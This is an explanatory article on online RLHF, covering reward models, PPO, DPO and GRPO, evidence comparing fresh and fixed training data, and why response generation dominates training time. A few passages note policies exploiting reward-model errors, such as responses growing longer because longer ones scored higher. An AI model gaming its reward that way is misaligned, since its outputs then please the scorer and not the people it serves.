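# The Cost of Generating Responses During Online RLHF

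## What is online RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to produce answers that people prefer. It became widely known through OpenAI's use of it to train ChatGPT. Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text from the web. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

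The last of these steps is "online" if the language model learns from responses it writes during training, and "offline" if it learns from a dataset assembled beforehand. Online training tends to produce better models, but the model must write a lot of text, which often takes up most of the training time.

### One step of training

The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the actions are pieces of text. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response.

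Suppose the prompt asks the policy to explain to a child why the sky is blue. The policy writes two responses, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the two responses differ. The reward model takes the prompt and each response and returns a score, say 1.8 for a clear explanation and 0.3 for one that strays into the physics of scattering. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the clear explanation more probable and the other one less. In the next step, the updated policy responds to a new prompt.

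Real training runs process many prompts in each step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 user requests for 1,500 steps, using 32 requests per step. Each request came up about 48 times. In the fully online runs, the policy generated new responses each time because its weights had changed since it generated the earlier ones.

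Standard RLHF is simpler than most reinforcement learning problems because a response does not affect which prompt comes next. A robot's movement, by contrast, changes the situation in which it must choose its next movement. Lambert explains that the whole response usually counts as a single action with a single reward. A practical drawback is that the reward model cannot score a response until it is complete.

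### How a reward model learns preferences

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. It is trained on comparisons between responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with a model from the AI company Anthropic, saw two possible responses at each turn and chose one. Other developers ask for rankings. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's labellers typically ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. Every pair in a ranking became a comparison, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36.

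The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, links scores to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_c$ (chosen) to response $y_r$ (rejected) for the prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Fitting the model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

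$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores hard in the other direction. Only the difference between scores matters: adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change nothing. A score of 1.8 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the update rules described below mostly work with comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

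### The objective: reward minus a penalty

Training should not simply maximize the average score, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained far enough to raise its scores will produce responses that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues measured this by fitting separate reward models to two halves of their comparison data, then training policies against one model and checking them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores.

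Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

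Developers choose very different coefficients for the KL penalty. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Their KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of reward. A 0.1-point difference in reward corresponds to a preference probability of about 52.5%. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a coefficient of 0.04.

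The need to generate text during training comes from the small subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ in the objective. The average runs over responses drawn from the policy as it currently stands. No one can compute it exactly, because the number of possible responses is astronomical, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample. Wang and colleagues derive the direction in which the weights should move:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

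The last factor is the weight change that would make the response $y$ more probable, and the bracket before it determines how strongly to apply it. After the update, $\pi_\theta$ is a different distribution, so the old sample no longer represents it exactly. The algorithm must draw a new sample or correct for the mismatch.

### PPO, online DPO and GRPO

Updates based on raw scores are noisy. If every response to an easy prompt scores around 5, the formula above makes all of them more probable, including the worst. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected score. The difference is called the advantage, and it is positive when a response scores better than expected. Three algorithms account for most of the research on the cost of generation. They differ in what they compare each response with, and therefore in how many responses they need.

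Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, can learn from one response per prompt. It obtains its baseline from a value model, an additional network, usually about as large as the policy, that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

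$A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated it. The ratio allows PPO to make several updates from one batch of responses; Lambert says one to four is common. Clipping limits how far those updates can go. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a token with a positive advantage more probable stops increasing the objective once the token is 20% more probable than when it was generated. RLHF normally subtracts the KL penalty from each token's reward before computing the advantages.

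Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a pair of responses and no value model. It rests on a mathematical shortcut. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

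$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

DPO was originally an offline method that learns from a fixed set of response pairs. Online DPO uses the same loss, but the current policy writes the responses and a judge decides which one counts as chosen. *Voxtral* (2025), the technical report on a family of speech models from the French company Mistral, describes the basic version, in which the policy writes two responses and a reward model ranks them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a variant in which another language model picks the winner. The method needs at least two responses, but the policy can write more. Lanchantin and colleagues had it write a larger set for each instruction and trained on only the highest-scoring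 and lowest-scoring responses, so the rest were generated but never used in the update.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, needs a whole group. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies its own baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

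Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token of a response receives the same advantage, which then takes the place of $A_t$ in PPO's clipped objective:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right],$$

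where the first sum runs over the $G$ responses, the second runs over the $n_i$ tokens of response $i$, and $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence at each token. If all the scores in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the fraction has no value. Implementations avoid this with a small constant in the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does; the advantages then come out as zero. Some versions leave out the division altogether, among them the one that Lanchantin and colleagues used, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores barely differ.

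GRPO avoids the memory and computation that PPO uses for a value model, but it requires more responses. Shao and colleagues generated 64 responses to each question and made a single update from each batch. Lanchantin and colleagues used groups of eight in their main mathematics experiments. When generation is the slow part of training, it is unclear whether the savings outweigh the extra generation.

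### What "online" can mean

The loop described so far keeps the reward model fixed, generates new responses with the latest policy at every step, and runs without human involvement once started. Generation affects training time most directly in this setup, because each update can begin only after new responses have been generated.

Training can also regenerate the responses only occasionally. Lanchantin and colleagues define $s$ as the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. Training is fully online at $s = 1$, offline if the generating model is never refreshed, and semi-online in between. They tested semi-online intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates. A longer interval does not by itself reduce the number of responses, but it lets the generating model produce all the responses for that interval in parallel, without waiting for the updates. A related term, iterative training,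 usually means a full pass over the dataset between refreshes.

Bai and colleagues used "online" in another sense, to mean collecting fresh human labels. Their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few comparisons to learn from. Roughly once a week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old data, and trained new reward models and policies. They noted that this departs from the conventional use of the word, since each round trained a new model instead of continuing with the same one. The main expense is human labour, but the policy still learned by PPO from its own responses within each round, so generating those responses added to the expense.

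### Rewards from a checker

Nothing in the loop requires the score to come from a model of human preferences. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the correct one; for a programming task, it can run the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Strictly speaking it is not RLHF, but the policy still writes responses, something scores them, and PPO, DPO or GRPO performs the update. Lanchantin and colleagues ran both kinds of training through the same software, with a reward model for everyday requests and an answer checker for mathematics. (The subject matter does not settle which kind of reward is in use: Shao and colleagues trained on mathematics with a learned reward model.)

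For this reason, much of the recent evidence on efficiency comes from mathematics and code. The study behind ScaleRL, a training recipe that Wang and colleagues describe, covered these two domains and used more than 400,000 hours of processor time.

The speed measurements in this evidence should carry over to RLHF once they allow for response length, because a response of 1,000 tokens takes as long to generate whether a network or a checker scores it. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 2,048 tokens for mathematics and 1,024 for everyday requests. Findings about what the policy learns are less likely to carry over. A checker typically marks a response right or wrong, while a reward model gives graded scores with biases that a policy can exploit. In the same experiments, responses to everyday requests grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer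 responses higher scores. Training on older responses, with the generating model refreshed only every 100 updates, worked well for mathematics but was too unstable with the settings used for everyday requests.

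## What do fresh responses gain over a fixed dataset?

Generating responses during training is justified only if it produces a better policy than training on responses written beforehand. In the most direct comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct offline, online, and with the generator refreshed every $s$ updates. The model itself generated the offline responses before training, and the same reward model or answer checker scored them as in the other runs.

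The main test for everyday requests was AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares the policy's answers with reference answers. The version used here corrects for that model's tendency to favour long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark. Math500 and NuminaMath measure the percentage of mathematics problems the policy answers correctly.

| Training | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) | Math500 | NuminaMath |
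|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | – | – | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 49.8 | – | – |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval and Math500. Fresh responses supplied the rest, and most of that gain remained when the generator was slightly out of date. On AlpacaEval, refreshing the generator every 10 updates captured 95% of the difference between offline and online DPO. On Math500, refreshing it every 100 updates caused no measurable loss.

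### How firm is that result?

Offline and online training differ by 30 points on AlpacaEval, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5, so the gap is very unlikely to be noise in the test. The mathematics gaps are smaller but still clear, at 5.0 points on Math500 (standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6) and 3.2 points on NuminaMath (standard errors of about 0.5).

The differences among the online and semi-online runs are harder to interpret. The standard errors cover uncertainty in testing a finished model, but not variation between repeated training runs. On AlpacaEval, the run with $s=5$ scored 2.9 points below the run with $s=10$ despite using fresher responses, which suggests that such variation could amount to a few points. Periodic refreshing looks less favourable on Arena-Hard, where $s=10$ captured only 39% of the gap between offline and online DPO, while $s=5$ captured 95%. An interval of 10 may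 be too long for some kinds of request.

Athene-RM-8B supplied the training scores for everyday requests and, after an adjustment for length, was also used to select the best checkpoint. Using the same reward model for both favours policies that exploit its errors. The gain is probably real, because the GPT-4 judges were separate models, but no humans judged the answers. The gain was also narrow, since online DPO on everyday requests alone reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

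All of these runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of up to about 200 billion parameters and found that larger ones benefited less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same size. The value of fresh responses could therefore differ for larger models.

Lanchantin and colleagues also did not report elapsed times, so their results show how good the policy is after training but not how much time a longer interval saves.

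### Why does a fixed dataset fall short?

It is not obvious that online training should outperform training on a fixed dataset, because generating new responses adds no new human judgement. The reward model learns from human comparisons, and DPO can learn from the same comparisons directly.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested five possible explanations for the gap. In place of human raters, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to label pairs of responses for four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained the offline policies directly on these pairs. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the pairs and used it to judge new responses. All the policies had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, IPO,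 which is closely related to DPO's.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, because both kinds eventually got worse with further training. Online training generally gave better results at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks, even though the researchers tried several settings for offline training and only one for online.

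Online training seems to benefit from using responses that come from a policy close to the one learning from them. Tang and colleagues tested whether a wider variety of responses could explain the benefit instead. They saved every response from an online run, together with its label, and trained a new policy on that collection. In the original order, the new run reproduced the old one, and slight shuffling did no harm. In random order, the policy saw exactly the same responses but did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat task. Variety alone therefore cannot explain the gap between online and offline training. If closeness to the current policy matters, that would also explain why occasionally refreshing the responses works.

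Offline training barely improved on the starting policy when the fixed dataset came from a fully trained online policy, even though those responses were much better than what the starting policy usually wrote. Offline training worked better on pairs of responses when at least one came from the starting policy.

Offline policies were better than online policies at telling good responses from bad ones, so a weakness in this skill doesn't explain why they wrote worse responses. On the fixed dataset, the offline policies identified the preferred response 60–70% of the time, while the online policies did so less than half the time.

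The DPO loss helps explain how this can happen. Suppose the starting policy assigns a probability of 10% to each of two responses, and training lowers the chosen response to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, because the chosen response is now five times as probable as the rejected one. But the policy writes the chosen response half as often as before, and 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the dataset, which could be good or terrible. An online run would soon sample some of those responses and get feedback on them. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preferred responses in the dataset did become less probable during training, most of all in the offline runs.

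*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a small example. Offline DPO with a weak KL penalty often produced output in an invalid format. Online GRPO produced valid output every time, even without a KL penalty, because any invalid response it generated received a reward of −1. The comparison changes both the algorithm and the source of the data, so the improvement can't be attributed to fresh responses alone.

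Tang and colleagues last tested whether the loss function or the size of the policy explained the gap between offline and online training. When they replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response in each pair, the gap remained on most tasks, but the shuffled online responses now worked about as well as the ordered ones. Order may therefore matter only for losses that compare two responses. Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

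A more recent theory gives variety a larger role. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, start from the idea of coverage, which measures how well the sampled responses reveal the differences that matter for the ideal policy. A first batch of responses moves the policy towards the ideal. The improved policy then writes a second batch with better coverage, which gives a more accurate update, and so on. If $C$ is the coverage threshold and $\varepsilon$ the remaining error, the number of samples needed grows roughly as

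$$n_{\text{offline}} \sim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \sim C \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 0.1, the factors multiplying $C$ are 100 and 2.3. For an error of 0.01, they are 10,000 and 4.6. The online policy in this analysis changes only after each full batch, so the theory also supports periodic refreshing.

Kim and colleagues' analysis does not fit all the experiments. It implies that responses from an already well-trained policy should make an excellent fixed dataset, but Tang and colleagues found them nearly useless. Tang and colleagues had noticed a similar conflict with earlier theories, and suspected that it came from the common assumption that the policy behind a dataset could have generated any possible response. In practice, a dataset covers very few of them. Kim and colleagues also assume that the preference labels follow the true preferences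 exactly, whereas a reward model makes mistakes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, another theoretical analysis, concludes that standard RLHF, offline DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on the shortcomings of the reward model and the policy.

### When is a fixed dataset good enough?

Offline DPO needs no generator or reward model running during training, and it can use responses from models much better than the policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a low-compute compromise, which is to mix existing data with one batch of responses that the policy generates before training.

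Responses from other models are especially useful when the policy is weak. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a policy's own responses with those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset written by a variety of models. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from the dataset. Zephyr-7B, which started with a much lower score, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from the dataset. Phi-2, a smaller model, lost 1.6 points with its own responses and gained 0.2 with the dataset.

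A second round of training changed the result for Zephyr. After learning from the dataset, it gained 12.5 points from its own responses, against 3.0 from another round on the dataset. *InCo-DPO* (2025) similarly found that responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct worked better than the policy's own for Mistral-Base, but worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already learned to follow instructions. This is probably because a policy cannot learn from good responses it almost never writes, a limit on online training that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, also points out. For a weak model, it makes sense to start with a fixed dataset and generate fresh responses later.

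The benefit also varies by task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses or on UltraFeedback's. Compared with training on UltraFeedback's, training on its own responses gave an AlpacaEval win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding, but about 3 points lower on creative writing and personal recommendations. Overall, the two sources gave almost equal win rates, 27.3% and 27.9%, and an even mixture reached 29.4%.

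This is weaker evidence against online training than it may seem. Li and Khashabi called the policy's own responses "on-policy", but the policy wrote them all before training, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs. Their experiment shows that it mattered little overall who wrote the responses in a fixed dataset, but they did not test refreshing those responses during training. Other choices can also make a large difference. Both studies trained the same model on its own initial responses with DPO, yet the AlpacaEval score rose by 2.9 points in one and 25.9 in the other. The studies used different prompts, reward models and lengths of training.

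Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found a similarly uneven benefit in mathematics. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, an online version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K benchmark, against 49.1% for offline DPO. Supervised training on correct solutions reached 54.4%, so much of that gap comes from DPO's poor result. On the harder MATH benchmark, all five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, offline DPO was slightly ahead on GSM8K. Li did no online training at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the advantage lasts as models grow.

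In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) present the most serious challenge to the case for fresh responses. They found the usual gap with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where online training produced AlpacaEval win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. They then changed the loss by regularly updating the reference model to the policy from the previous step and clipping each token's probability ratio before it entered the loss. With these changes, offline training matched online training. The modified offline training was also more than six times faster than online GRPO, which took over 12 times as long as ordinary offline GRPO.

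The method still depends on suitable data. Results were significantly worse with the quarter of responses that were least probable under the starting model, those with an average token probability below roughly 70%. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a fixed dataset works best when it is close to the starting policy.

Liu and colleagues' result also makes the mathematics scores in the table harder to interpret. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model during their online and semi-online DPO runs for mathematics, but kept it fixed in the offline run. Some of the 5-point gap on Math500 may come from updating the reference model rather than from fresh responses. The AlpacaEval comparison does not have this problem, because the reference model stayed fixed in all the DPO runs for everyday requests.

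## Why does generating responses take so long?

Fresh responses usually lead to a better policy, but generating them uses the processor inefficiently. A language model must finish one token before starting the next, and the processor has to read all of the model's weights from memory for every token. A training update works on text that already exists, so it can process all the tokens in parallel.

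### One token at a time

Language models generate responses one token at a time, in a process called decoding. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens together in a single pass, which gives the probabilities the software uses to pick the first token of the response. The software adds this token to the text and runs the model again to pick the next one. A 512-token response therefore takes about 512 passes.

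In each pass, the model's attention layers relate the newest token to all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its key and its value. These numbers stay the same once the model has computed them, so the software stores them for reuse in the KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token, so the work in its main layers grows in proportion to the response's length rather than the square of that length. However, every pass must also read the keys and values of all the earlier tokens.

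The weights are normally the larger burden. A processor's computing cores can hold only a tiny part of a large model, so the weights have to move from main memory to the cores in every pass. When the model is generating a single response, the cores do one multiplication and one addition with each weight, then need the next weight. So memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, determines how quickly the model writes.

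An update avoids this problem because the response is already complete. The probability of the 300th token depends only on the 299 tokens before it, which are all available. The model can therefore process all 512 tokens in one pass, using each weight for every token once the cores have it. A backward pass then calculates how to change the weights, also handling the tokens in parallel. Scoring works in parallel too, since the reward model reads a finished response.

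### An example with one processor

Consider a model with 8 billion weights in 16-bit precision, which takes two bytes per weight or 16 GB in total. It runs on an H100, a processor that Nvidia makes for AI. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists 80 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second and 989 trillion operations per second at this precision. The time to read the weights once is

$$\frac{16 \text{ GB}}{3.35 \text{ TB/s}} \approx 4.8 \text{ ms}.$$

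Each token takes at least 4.7 ms to generate, so a 512-token response takes at least 2.4 seconds. Very little of this is arithmetic. A model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ operations per token, here 16 billion. The H100 can do these in 0.016 ms, so its cores are idle more than 99% of the time.

Training on the same response takes about $6N$ operations per token: $2N$ for the forward pass and $4N$ for the backward pass. For 512 tokens, that is 25 trillion operations, or 25 ms at an H100's advertised speed. *All About Rooflines* notes that H100s usually reach only 80–85% of that speed, so the time is about 30 ms. PPO and GRPO may add two more forward passes, to compute the response's probability under the version of the model that generated it and under the reference model. This brings the total to $10N$ operations per token and about 50 ms. Generating a single response on its own thus takes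 roughly 50 to 80 times as long as training on it, even though generation needs much less arithmetic.

This comparison simplifies both training and decoding. Training needs extra memory for the optimizer, which keeps running records for each weight. For a 13-billion-parameter model, *How To Scale Your Model* estimates 40 GB for the weights and 100 GB for these records. In proportion, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 86 GB in total, slightly more than one H100 has, before counting intermediate results. Decoding also takes more time than reading memory alone. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* adds the time to send data between processors and fixed delays, such as the time to launch each computation.

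### Sharing the weights across a batch

The obvious remedy is to write many responses at once. With 32 responses, the processor still reads the weights once per pass but produces 32 tokens instead of one. Each pass takes only slightly longer, so the processor time per response falls almost 32-fold.

This works until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With $B$ responses, a pass needs $2NB$ operations, while the weights still occupy $2N$ bytes. If the processor performs $C$ operations and reads $W$ bytes per second, the two times are equal when

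$$\frac{2NB}{C} = \frac{2N}{W}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = \frac{C}{W} = \frac{989 \text{ trillion}}{3.35 \text{ trillion}} \approx 295.$$

Beyond about 300 responses, each additional one makes the pass longer. This threshold does not depend on the model's size, and newer hardware has not changed it much. *GPUs for LLMs* gives 281 for Nvidia's later B200, which has both faster arithmetic and more memory bandwidth.

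At this batch size, generating 295 responses of 512 tokens each would take about 4 seconds, including the time to read their KV caches. That is 13 ms per response, less than the 25 ms of arithmetic needed to train on it. So reading the weights for every token can't by itself explain why generation takes up most of the time in real training runs. Those runs must generate responses less efficiently than this calculation assumes.

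One reason is the KV cache. Responses can share the weights, but each has its own keys and values, so a larger batch means more caches to store and read. The size of a cache depends on the model's design. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers of two bytes. Each token therefore adds

$$2 \times 2 \times 128 \times 8 \times 32 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

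or 128 KiB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. That is small next to 16 GB of weights, but it adds up over thousands of tokens and hundreds of responses.

With the weights in place, an H100 has 64 GB left. How To Scale Your Model gives a formula for the shortest possible pass, in which $K$ is the size of one response's cache:

$$t_{\text{pass}} = \frac{B K}{W} + \max\left(\frac{2NB}{C},\; \frac{2N}{W}\right).$$

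Applying it to an H100 filled with as many responses as it can hold gives the following limits.

| Response length (tokens) | Cache per response | Responses that fit | Tokens per second, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 67 MB | 953 | 27,600 |
| 2,048 | 268 MB | 238 | 10,000 |
| 8,192 | 1.07 GB | 59 | 2,500 |
| 32,768 | 4.29 GB | 14 | 620 |

These speeds apply to the end of the responses, when the caches are full; earlier tokens come faster. The calculation also ignores the prompts and any working memory, but the trend is still steep. Going from 512 to 32,768 tokens cuts generation speed by a factor of about 45. Attention also needs more arithmetic over long texts, but this slows the update by only about a third, from roughly 20,000 tokens per second to 13,000. Long responses therefore take longer to generate both because they contain more tokens and because each token takes longer.

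This problem was worse in older models. In Llama 2 13B, the cache for a single 8,192-token response takes 6.7 GB. How To Scale Your Model calculates that on eight of Google's TPU v5e processors, writing 16 responses at once would generate only 3.9 times as many tokens per second as writing one, and more than 16 would not fit. If the cache were one-fifth the size, writing 16 at once would generate 9.2 times as many tokens per second as writing one, and many more would fit. Llama 3 has a smaller cache because several attention heads share each set of keys and values.

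### How much of a training step is generation?

Researchers usually report the generation share, the fraction of a training step's elapsed time spent generating responses. *OPTune* (2024) provides the most relevant figure for RLHF. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with online DPO and a reward model on eight Nvidia A100s, the predecessor to the H100, and limited responses to 512 tokens. Generation took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1% and scoring 0.1%.

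That is much more than the ideal calculation would suggest for such short responses, although Chen and colleagues chose their batch sizes to use the processors well. The gap is probably partly because responses end at different times. As the short ones finish, the batch shrinks, but the processors must still read all the weights at each step to extend the few that remain. The software may also have slowed generation, since the experiments used a general training library, and specialised inference engines can generate text much faster. The figure for scoring is also odd. The reward model was about as large as the policy, so by operation count scoring should have taken around a quarter as long as the DPO update. The training phase may have been inefficient as well, in which case generation was further from its ideal speed than the 71.8% figure suggests.

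Most other measurements come from reasoning tasks, and most use GRPO. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) timed a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 Huawei processors. *TAILROLL* (2026), by much the same team, proposes a way of scheduling generation and reports measurements of four other cases. *SRT* (Chang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared four training algorithms on a small model. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra et al., 2026) timed two mathematics runs on 32 Nvidia GB200 processors.

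| Study | Policy | Type of training | Generation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7B | Chat, up to 512 tokens | 71.8% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, survey | Qwen3-32B | Response lengths from production traffic | 49% |
| | Qwen3-32B | Same prompts, longer responses | 58% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, *TAILROLL* | Qwen3-14B | Lengths based on production traffic | 50% |
| | Qwen3-32B | Lengths based on production traffic | 55% |
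| | Qwen3-14B | AMC12 (competition mathematics) | 66% |
| | Qwen3-14B | Multitask | 76% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics, four algorithms | 65% on average |
| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, from an untrained reasoner | 66% |
| | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, from a trained reasoner | 72% |

In all of these runs, generation took at least about half of the time in each step. The survey also cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%.

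Response length accounts for some of the spread in generation's share of step time. The clearest evidence comes from the survey, where the model, prompts and hardware stayed the same while the responses got longer, and the share rose from 49% to 58%. But in the *TAILROLL* measurements, AMC12 had a lower generation share than the multitask workload, even though its median response had 5,434 tokens compared with 366. Generation took longer on AMC12, at 645 seconds per step against 238, but the shares imply that the rest of the step also took longer, about 330 seconds against 75, because the update had more tokens to process. The multitask responses also varied more in length. Their 99th percentile was 17 times the median, compared with 1.6 times for AMC12, where an 8,192-token limit cut off the longest responses.

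Generation can also take up a large share of a step because the rest of the step is short. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, generation took almost as long with PPO (31.5 seconds) as with GRPO (31.8 seconds). Its share was 66% with PPO and 74% with GRPO, because everything else took 16 seconds with PPO and 11 with GRPO. This is consistent with PPO also having to train a value model.

Hardware also affects the share of each training step spent on generation. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a run that spread generation over 64 processors, each with its own copy of a 14-billion-parameter model. Generation would take up more of the step with fewer copies, or with a model too large to fit on one processor.

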